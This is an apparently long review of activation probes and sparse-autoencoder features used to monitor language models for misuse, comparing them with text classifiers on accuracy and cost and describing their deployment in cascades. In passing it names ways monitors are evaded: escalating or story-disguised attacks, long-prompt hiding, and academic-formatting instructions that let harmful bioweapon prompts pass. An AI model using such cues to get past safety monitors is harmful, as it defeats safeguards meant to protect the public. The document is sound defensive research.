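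Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they trained probes and set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.0% |
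| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The mean probe missed nearly every attack, and the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged most of the harmless prompts. According to the paper's text, attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but in its results they missed many attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. The MultiMax figure is probably not typical of the design, because its results varied a lot between training runs and a version with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts.

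The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites and improves programs with a language model, to search for better probe designs. It tried about 2,500, starting from an attention probe, and rediscovered MultiMax early on. A later design used both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the prompt. Its performance differed from the rolling-window probe's by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

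Smoothing within one window may not prevent a false alarm when an innocent text contains a cluster of alarming words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes requiring evidence from several windows before the monitor raises a flag. But a dangerous one-sentence request may not produce enough evidence to be flagged.

For short texts, using only the last token's score can work best, because the guarded model has mixed information from earlier tokens into that token's activations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested this on texts of at most 512 tokens. Last-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the mean over all tokens. But McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently badly in their tests, while attention, softmax and mean probes did best. They think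 this is because judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation.

Learned attention isn't always an improvement either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it consistently did worse than a plain mean, especially on long replies. An attention probe has to learn both which tokens matter and how to score them, which is hard when the training data contains few harmful examples. Developers therefore have to test the options on the kind of text the monitor will be used on.

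### Judging a reply while the model is writing it

The probe described so far works with the complete text. To stop a harmful reply partway through, it has to make a decision after every token, which is called *streaming* detection.

As with Anthropic's earlier output classifier, the training labels do not show where the harm begins. Suppose that two exchanges in the training data start with the same 200 harmless tokens, and then one turns harmful and the other does not. Every token in the first exchange has the label 1, and every token in the second has the label 0. At each shared token, ordinary training tries to minimise

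−log *p* − log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest at *p* = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on an opening that is harmless in both cases.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this in the January 2026 system. The first was to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This keeps a single odd token from deciding the result. Of the window sizes the researchers tried, about 16 tokens worked best, while much smaller or larger windows let more attacks through.

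They also changed how much each moment counts towards the loss. If ℓₜ is the ordinary loss for the smoothed score at token *t*, the new loss is

loss = Σₜ *a*ₜ ℓₜ, where *a*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The weights *a*ₜ add up to 1, and the highest scores get most of the weight. The number τ controls how much more weight the highest scores get, and the researchers set it to 1. The formula resembles the softmax average above, but it weights the training penalties instead of combining the scores into one verdict.

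Suppose an exchange has four smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and +3. The last score gets 99.7% of the weight, and the other three get about 0.1% each. The table compares the ordinary average loss with the weighted loss for each possible label.

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, these scores are correct: low during the harmless opening and high once the harm appears. Ordinary training still penalises the probe heavily for the low scores in the opening, whereas the weighted loss hardly does. If the exchange is harmless, the final +3 is a false alarm that would have stopped the reply, and the weighted loss penalises it about four times as much as the ordinary average does.

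The probe can't reduce its loss by giving everything a low score. If all four scores in a harmful exchange were −4, they would have equal weight and the loss would be about 4. Training would then push the scores up until at least part of the exchange scored high.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried gradually shifting training towards the highest estimate so far, as Anthropic had done for its 2025 output classifier, but the softmax-weighted loss worked better.

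When the probe is in use, the system replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, so it stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the moving average, so the probe runs under slightly different conditions from those it was trained under.

The weighted loss works best if harmful replies usually begin harmlessly, and there is some evidence that they do. *Kelp* (2025), a paper on another streaming monitor, used a language model to find the first harmful word in each sample. That word was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of samples. The Kelp monitor's training encourages low scores at the start of a reply and high scores at the end of a harmful one. It does this only near the two ends, because a stronger assumption about where harm appears reduced accuracy.

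A probe may not always need special training to monitor text as it is generated. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a classifier on the activations of complete texts, then reapplies it to the text so far after each new token. This is simpler, but it relies on patterns from complete texts also appearing in unfinished ones.

It is hard to test whether a streaming monitor stops a reply at the right moment. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that a monitor can look effective by reacting to a harmful question, without detecting when the answer becomes harmful. To address this, the report labels growing portions of each reply, adding one sentence at a time, to find where the harm starts. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point, even though the user might already have received useful information. They acknowledge that this may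 underestimate how many attacks succeed.

### Retraining only the last layer

A linear probe scores each token separately, so it relies on the guarded model having already combined the information the probe needs. A separate text classifier can do much more of its own analysis but uses far more computation. In a 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate option, retraining only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier.

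The system runs the guarded model as usual up to its last layer. The original last layer then produces the reply, while a retrained copy of that layer uses the same activations to assess harm. The guarded model's answers stay the same because its original layers do not change.

The researchers added a short request for a verdict to the end of the prompt and trained the copied layer to complete it with "harmful" or "not". The probability of "harmful" is the score. Unlike a linear probe, the retrained layer can combine information from different tokens and respond to combinations of activations.

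The study's figures for added computation are illustrative because the model's design is confidential. A retrained layer would add about 4.25% to the computation needed to run the guarded model, compared with 0.1% for a simple probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. A *suffix probe*, which adds a similar question but uses only a linear probe on the final token, would add 3%. The added question also slightly delays a check on the prompt, because the guarded model has to process the question first.

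Developers could instead train the whole guarded model to classify requests while it answers them. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this because it could affect the quality of the answers, complicate training, and make the monitor harder to update. With a separate last layer, developers can retrain the monitor without changing the model that customers use.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one, even though retraining more layers gives the classifier more room to adapt. The differences were no larger than those between training runs of the same design. This suggests that the earlier layers already provide most of what the classifier needs.

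## How do probes compare with classifiers that read the text?

A probe takes so little compute to run that it can be worth using even if it is less accurate than a text classifier. Its accuracy determines whether it can replace the classifier or only work alongside it. Four studies tested both kinds of monitor on the same examples.

| Study | Guarded model | What the monitors looked for | What they checked |
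|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | The largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models | Requests for help with bioweapons | Prompts |
| McKenzie and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | High-stakes conversations | Conversations |
| Kramár and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Prompts |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Prompts and replies |

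The tasks and measures differ too much to compare scores between studies, but each study included text classifiers of several sizes.

### How large a text classifier can a probe match?

In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues trained their monitors on about 70,000 prompts written by language models. Half were attempts to get information about building bioweapons, and half were harmless. To test the monitors, they disguised a fixed set of dangerous biology questions in various ways, some of which did not appear in training. This gave them about 4,000 harmful prompts. They added 2,500 prompts that human red-teamers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model.

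The four sizes of text classifier needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the guarded model. The table shows where the other monitors ranked among them on log-space AUROC. The computation figures are illustrative ones from the study.

| Monitor | Computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over all tokens | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% text classifier |
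| Probe, exponential moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% text classifier |

The first two probes in the table were trained the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. That change moved the probe from below the smallest text classifier to above the two smallest.

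On examples like those in its training data, the retrained layer had no lower loss than much smaller text classifiers, but it did far better than they did on the unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues think it generalises better because it builds on a larger model. If so, reusing the guarded model's activations gives a monitor some of the benefits of a large model with only the compute of a small one.

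The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the small text classifiers. The researchers note that a company could train one on far more data than they used, which would improve it without making it more expensive to run.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern with models that anyone can download. They trained their probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections, including medical notes, posts about mental health and red-teaming prompts in several languages. GPT-4o also labelled the test examples, and the researchers checked some labels by hand. They discarded ambiguous cases, which probably made the test easier than real monitoring.

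The researchers used Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters as text classifiers. They prompted models of every size to judge the conversations, and also fine-tuned the smaller ones on the probe's training data.

The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. It beat the models with 1 billion parameters and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion. The largest prompted models did better than the probe, but the size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives the prompted Llama 3.3 70B a score of 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another. The probe needs about a millionth as much computation as a text classifier with 8 billion parameters.

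Probes that match a medium-sized text classifier still miss many high-stakes conversations at the low false positive rates that a blocking monitor needs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches many more cases.

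The average also hides large differences between the collections. On the multilingual red-teaming prompts, the probe beat every text classifier except the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. On the mental health posts, it did worse than nearly all the text classifiers, and the researchers don't know why. A company that tested on only one of these collections could choose the wrong monitor.

A probe is easy to adapt. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved the probe noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. But the researchers did not give the text classifiers the same extra examples, so this result shows the value of relevant training data more than an advantage of probes.

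Anthropic's later probe came closer to replacing a text classifier. In a January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe and two text classifiers on their collection of about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, with each monitor set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, fewer than got past the smaller classifier and almost as few as got past the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

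The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Ordinary chats like those in WildChat probably contain few such requests, so monitors with equal flag rates on WildChat could still flag a working chemist's requests at different rates.

### Where does each kind do better?

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed comparison, testing 13 probes and three Gemini models on nine sets of prompts. Two sets contain ordinary traffic, mostly coding requests, and one of these sets has very long prompts. Two others contain legitimate security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened, either as single prompts or as longer conversations.

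The other five sets contain attacks. Some are short and direct, some are inside huge collections of code, and others are conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The last two sets contain short attacks disguised either with publicly known jailbreaks or by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each one as part of a story.

The table compares three of the probes with the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "selected probe" is the rolling-window attention probe described earlier, which the researchers chose for further experiments.

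| Test set | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
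| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Escalating conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Overall weighted error** | **6.18%** | **3.53%** | **2.64%** | **2.04%** |

Of the three probes, only the selected one handles attacks in long prompts. It also misses fewer of the known jailbreaks and flags fewer of the legitimate security questions than Flash does.

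Flash is much better than the probes at recognising attacks that escalate over a conversation or that Gemini rewrote as stories. In both cases the harmful purpose may become clear only from the whole text, which could disadvantage a probe that averages over 10 tokens. Training data may also matter, since the probes learned from only 41 examples of attacks over several turns.

Overall, Flash's error is 0.6 percentage points lower than the selected probe's. Flagging ordinary traffic less often lowers Flash's error by about 0.4 points relative to the probe's, and missing fewer attacks lowers it by another 0.4, but flagging more security questions raises it by almost 0.3. If Flash had falsely flagged about a dozen more long ordinary prompts, the two errors would have been equal.

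In the paper's results table, a variant of the selected probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although the text says this variant outperforms all the language models. That claim may be left over from the original weighting, under which two rolling-window probes do outperform them, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro.

Even if Flash is more accurate, the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using a smaller text classifier is a poor way to cut the cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models, missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts, and its overall error of 3.71% was higher than a plain attention probe's.

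However, none of the three Gemini models had been fine-tuned for the task. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their original prompt, but none reduced both false flags and misses. Fine-tuning might have improved the results more than rewriting the prompt, as it did in Anthropic's 2025 comparison of trained and prompted classifiers.

Simple probes also do poorly on long prompts partly because of their training data. When the researchers trained an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, and its overall error fell to 2.38%, the lowest of any probe. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit into the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The rolling-window design gets most of the same benefit when trained only on short prompts.

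AlphaEvolve, the automated search system, found a probe design with an error of 2.53%, about as good as the best designs the researchers made by hand. The design closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one on the score that guided the search, but only 28% of the gap in the final test, where the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues think some of the apparent progress came from lucky training runs rather than better designs.

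The search also received feedback on some long prompts, so its success on them is less surprising than the success of a design developed only on short ones. On public classification tasks where the training and test data were alike, the design it found had nearly the same AUROC as a plain attention probe. The design's main benefit therefore seems to be in handling unfamiliar inputs, especially long ones.

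### Do probes and text classifiers miss the same attacks?

Two monitors can be equally accurate but fail on different attacks. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If they miss the same 100, the probe catches nothing that the classifier misses. If their misses are independent, only about 10 attacks get past both.

Flagging everything that either monitor flags would also combine their false alarms. A common alternative is to average the two scores and choose a new threshold. Text that scores high on one monitor can then be flagged even if its score on the other is slightly low, and a weak false alarm from one monitor often falls below the threshold after averaging.

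Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ranked the red-teamers' exchanges by each monitor's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku classifier's, although all three monitors were trained on the same set of exchanges.

Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let through the fewest attacks of any combination, and substantially fewer than either monitor alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only a little, so adding a probe, which takes almost no compute, improved the Haiku classifier more than adding a second language model did. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which usually makes results look better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well.

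McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a text classifier often do better together, even when the text classifier is the weaker of the two. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters improved on the probe alone. But adding the same model with prompting instead of fine-tuning made the results much worse, presumably because its classifications were so poor.

Anthropic's probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers it was paired with came from Haiku 4.5 and an even smaller model. The probe may have helped because it came from a larger model, rather than because activations contain evidence of misuse that the text does not. A better test would combine the Haiku classifier with a text classifier built from Sonnet 4. Anthropic had one, which it used to label the probe's training data, but the paper doesn't report that combination.

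The other studies did use the guarded model itself as a text classifier, and their results are mixed. Adding a probe to the prompted Llama 3.3 70B did not improve on that model's best performance. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that putting a weaker monitor in front of a fully retrained copy of the guarded model sometimes improved results slightly. A probe also seemed to improve on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash was only prompted, and the uncertainty is large.

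Ciphers may be one case where activations help. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes defended against requests written in cipher better than language models did. The guarded model has to decode such a request to answer it, so its activations can reflect the hidden meaning even if a separate text classifier fails to decode it.

For a company choosing a monitor, cost matters more than the cause of the improvement. Running a text classifier as large as the model it guards could roughly double the cost of the service, while a probe adds almost nothing.

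### Using the probe to decide what needs a closer look

All four studies also tried a cascade in which the probe checks everything and a language model checks only some cases. The studies chose those cases in different ways.

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues sent every prompt that a first stage scored above a threshold to a large classifier, which was a retrained copy of the full guarded model, and treated the rest as harmless. This used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every prompt, with no significant loss of accuracy. When the total compute budget was below 5% of what the large classifier uses, the moving-average probe was the best first stage they tested.

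McKenzie and colleagues instead passed on the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, where the probe's classifications were least certain. These cases went to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination matched the Llama model alone while running it on only 40% of cases. Choosing cases near the median makes sense only because half of their test examples were high-stakes. In real traffic, the median conversation is ordinary and harmless, and the researchers don't recommend the method for a deployed system.

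Kramár and colleagues' system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to Flash. With the best thresholds, this cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending Flash more prompts than those thresholds allow made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

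The paper estimates that a cascade can do better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers used the test results to find the best point on the curve. The paper also gives the share of prompts that go to Flash at that point as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

Letting a probe flag prompts by itself saves some computation, but a confident false alarm then gets no second opinion. Anthropic's production system always gets one. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it in their 2026 paper, a probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates the reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

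final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

A negative score from the text classifier can outweigh a positive score from the probe, but only if it is far enough below 0. Suppose the system refuses anything with a final score above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a score of +2. If the text classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system refuses. If the text classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7 and the reply continues.

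During the shadow deployment in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

A probe makes the first stage almost free. If running the second stage costs 1 unit, as in the earlier example, the formula for cascades gives:

cost per exchange ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units

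This is about an eighth of the 0.43 units that the text-only cascade needs, in line with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. It is also 3.5% of the extra computation their older pair of input and output classifiers needed. If that pair added about 24% to the computation used to run the guarded model, as the original 2025 version did, the new system would add less than 1%.

The cascade saved less computation in production than the offline test had suggested. On the red-teamers' exchanges, a probe-first cascade could outperform the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of the computation. In production, the first stage passed on 5.5% of traffic, which gives a reduction of about 18 times. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may have set a lower threshold at the first stage to catch attacks unlike those in the test.

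The production system also refused slightly more queries than the text-only cascade, 0.050% against 0.036%. The two systems ran at different times, so changes in traffic could account for some of the difference, but the result fits the earlier finding that the probe flagged harmless science more often. Anthropic accepted a few more refusals in exchange for using much less computation. Determined attackers still get past both probes and text classifiers.

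### Which companies use probes?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all deployed activation-based monitors in their products. They have published much less about how these monitors perform in use than about the experiments behind them.

Kramár and colleagues do not say which versions of Gemini have Google's cyber probes, how much traffic the probes flag, or what happens when they flag something. Their published tests cover only prompts, so they don't show how well a probe would classify Gemini's replies.

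Anthropic extended its probes to cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the new probes monitor the model's internal activity as it generates a response and flag potential misuse in real time. Cyber Security News put the number of cybersecurity-specific probes at six. Flagging misuse does not necessarily stop it, and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) said Anthropic might add blocking of malicious traffic.

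Anthropic expanded its probes after analysing the 832 banned accounts. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model with stronger hacking abilities, the company relied on probes to monitor three categories of cyber activity and gave only vetted partners access, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the model's system card.

The detailed results from Anthropic's two studies do not apply to these cyber probes. One study covered only biological weapons, and the other covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's study suggests that cyber misuse may be harder to detect, since even its best monitors missed a large share of some kinds of attack and flagged many legitimate security questions.

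OpenAI's published catch rates for GPT-5.6 are for the whole two-tier monitor, so they don't show how much the activation classifiers in the first tier contribute.

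## What does interpretability add beyond a trained probe?

Researchers disagree about whether a probe counts as *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. Kramár and colleagues list it as a keyword of their paper on Gemini's probes. Some researchers in the field use a stricter definition, which covers only techniques that rely on people understanding what a model computes. That definition excludes a probe whose score feeds straight into an automatic block, because nobody needs to know what the probe's weights respond to. It also excludes reading a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning is output. Others use the word very broadly. Latent Space's notes to an interview about the interpretability company Goodfire describe a "science of deep learning" that covers everything from choosing training data to designing models.

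Whether a probe counts as interpretability doesn't affect how many attacks it catches. But probes detect misuse without anyone understanding the model, so their success doesn't show that understanding is useful for monitoring. Understanding might still be necessary to explain why a probe flagged something, or to find a kind of misuse that nobody has labelled.

### Turning activations into features

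Individual activations are hard to read because a model seems to spread each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a token's activations as a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero. If *x* is the list of activations, the strength of feature *i* is

*f*ᵢ = S(*e*ᵢ·*x* + *a*ᵢ)

and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

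*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights that detects the feature, *d*ᵢ is the pattern of activations that the feature stands for, and S sets weak values to zero. The numbers *a*ᵢ and *c* are constants. Training needs no labels. It reduces the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² while keeping most features at zero, so the autoencoder has to learn patterns that recur often enough to be useful building blocks.

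*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4o's activations for more than 140 billion tokens of text. It has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active on each token. A person or a language model can name a feature by reading the passages where that feature is strongest.

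To build a classifier from features, researchers can take each feature's highest value on any token in an example. They then keep the features whose values differ most, on average, between harmful and harmless examples, and train an ordinary probe on them. The invented example below shows the result for one prompt.

| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | 2.0 | 1.5 | +3.0 |
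| Large-scale production | 1.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| Academic formatting | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.5** |

The total gives a 62% probability of harm, but it would have been 92% without the academic formatting. A probe on raw activations could have the same weakness, but its weights would not have readable names.

### Do features make better classifiers?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected features to help with unfamiliar attacks. If a few features matched the concepts that make a request harmful, a probe limited to those features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), they tested this on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, training on some jailbreaks and testing on others. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text,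 such as a request to count the words in it.

The linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could even fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations than on the originals, which shows that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

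Because the linear probe is almost perfect on this test, features could do worse than the probe but hardly better. The test also looks much easier than Google's later cyberattack tests, in which even the best probes missed many attacks. Still, this result and similar ones elsewhere disappointed the team enough that it moved its effort away from basic research on sparse autoencoders.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic was more encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons. On most of the artificial test prompts, classifiers that used features did about as well as those that used raw activations, or slightly better. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded, the feature classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But on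 the one set of human prompts, the raw-activation classifiers did slightly better. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, suspected that the comparison had favored features. Bricken and colleagues had taken the highest value across tokens for both kinds of classifier. This suits features, each of which is supposed to have its own meaning, much better than it suits raw activations, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried attention probes.

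| Feature probe | Ordinary probes it had to beat | Share of tasks it won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value across tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

Feature probes looked far more useful before they were compared with a better ordinary probe. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the paper reports using 60 tasks for this comparison but the figures match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The researchers' main experiment was larger, with 113 tasks ranging from grammar to news headlines. They chose the best method for each task on validation data, and including feature probes among the options slightly lowered their average score. Feature probes also brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

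The evidence on unfamiliar languages conflicts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature detected English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. Tillman and Mossing found that feature probes trained on English to detect harassment and violence carried over to other languages less well than plain probes. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on extra biology text, which may have given it features that detect dangerous biology in many languages.

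On familiar data, Tillman and Mossing's feature probes beat plain probes on the last token, though they did not try attention probes. They got similar gains without an autoencoder by using a *prompted probe*, which adds a question about the text, much like Anthropic's suffix probe. The prompted probe needed fewer labelled examples than the feature probe and held up at least as well as a plain probe on unfamiliar data. With many labelled examples, all these probes could outperform GPT-4o's direct answer to the same question, but the study did not test a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task.

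The best-known commercial use of features is for privacy. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect names, addresses and other personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. Real messages were too sensitive to train on, so Goodfire trained the probes on artificial ones. In tests, probes on features generalized better to real messages than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the feature probes.

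The detector used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the main one. Prompting that model to find the personal data gave an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, of 51%. The feature probe raised the score to 96% and cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger models that performed about as well. However, an even smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, found as many items as the feature probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted. Most of the improvement over prompting may therefore come from training rather than from access to activations. According to the interview notes, features also sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting personal data.

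Feature probes have done better than ordinary probes in some settings, but not reliably enough to justify an autoencoder for accuracy alone. The case for feature probes depends more on what people can do with readable features.

### Explaining a flag to a reviewer

Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree, which classifies a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions. It checks for three features, one that responds to dangerous pathogens and two that respond to steps in turning a pathogen into a weapon. A reviewer could quickly see which features led to a flag. However, such trees were less accurate than a probe that combined many features, and the researchers did not test whether the trees helped reviewers make better decisions.

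Harmful intent may not reduce to three questions. Smith and colleagues needed about 20 features to fit their training data, and an explanation with 20 parts is hard to use. The features' automatic labels can also be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who trusted that label would misunderstand why the classifier had responded.

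A feature can also predict harm without being part of how the model produces its answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with false answers to trivia questions in seven small models. The researchers found the activation pattern that best separated false answers from true ones, then shifted the activations along it while the model answered. None of the false answers became correct at any of the six strengths tried. Either the pattern merely accompanies false answers, or the researchers shifted the activations in the wrong place or by the wrong amount. A reviewer should treat a list of active features as evidence about the prompt, not as an account of what the model was going to do.

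A language model that reads the conversation can explain a flag in ordinary sentences, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, and the reviewer can check each claim against the conversation. If a probe raised the flag, the language model's explanation may be unrelated to what triggered the probe. A reviewer can still use the explanation to decide whether the user broke the rules, but an engineer trying to find out why the probe keeps flagging chemistry teachers needs to know what triggered it, and features are more likely to help with that.

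### Finding false cues in the training data

Finding flaws in a probe's training data is the use of interpretability with the best support on misuse. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for recognising harmful requests responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could learn to treat any question as harmless. They also found other formatting differences, and removed them before their main tests. The ordinary linear probe that beat the feature probes had therefore benefited from data that features helped to clean.

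More worryingly, Bricken and colleagues found that their bioweapons classifier had learned to treat instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. They added three wordings of such instructions to each of 300 harmful prompts, and almost all of the 900 resulting prompts passed as harmless. The instructions also worked against the classifier trained on raw activations, although the researchers had discovered the cue through features. Polite thanks, a cue they found by inspecting individual raw activations, got far fewer prompts past either classifier.

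Inspecting individual activations is a weak alternative, though. Kantamneni and colleagues instead ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it scored highest. The probe was supposed to distinguish human writing from a chatbot's, but it responded most to punctuation. The chatbot's texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers had first found this flaw through a feature, but the ordinary probe also revealed it. Smith and colleagues think the same approach would probably have worked on their own data.

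A language model could also compare samples of the two classes and list the differences. None of these studies tried this, but it should work well for cues as visible as question marks. McKenzie and colleagues' word-counting classifier was enough for individual words. Features may be more useful for a style or theme with no fixed vocabulary, such as academic formatting.

Anyone can use features this way, even without access to the monitored model. Smith and colleagues point out that the flaws are in the data, so the features of a small open model can reveal them before a company trains a monitor for a larger model.

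Finding a false cue does not by itself fix the classifier. When Bricken and colleagues removed the formatting feature and retrained, performance stayed about the same on the human prompts but fell on most of their artificial test sets, many of which shared the same flaw. A developer who checked only the artificial sets would therefore have put the feature back.

### Discovering misuse that nobody has labelled

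An autoencoder learns its features without labels for what is harmful, so it could in principle pick up a kind of misuse before anyone has named it, though this use remains a suggestion. Analysts might look for features that are unusually active in recently banned accounts, read the passages where those features are strongest, and then search for the same features elsewhere. Goodfire argues that features learned from unlabelled text would help companies that have dozens of rules and little training data. Smith and colleagues also mention that features could be useful for exploration, but in their own work features mainly revealed facts about the datasets.

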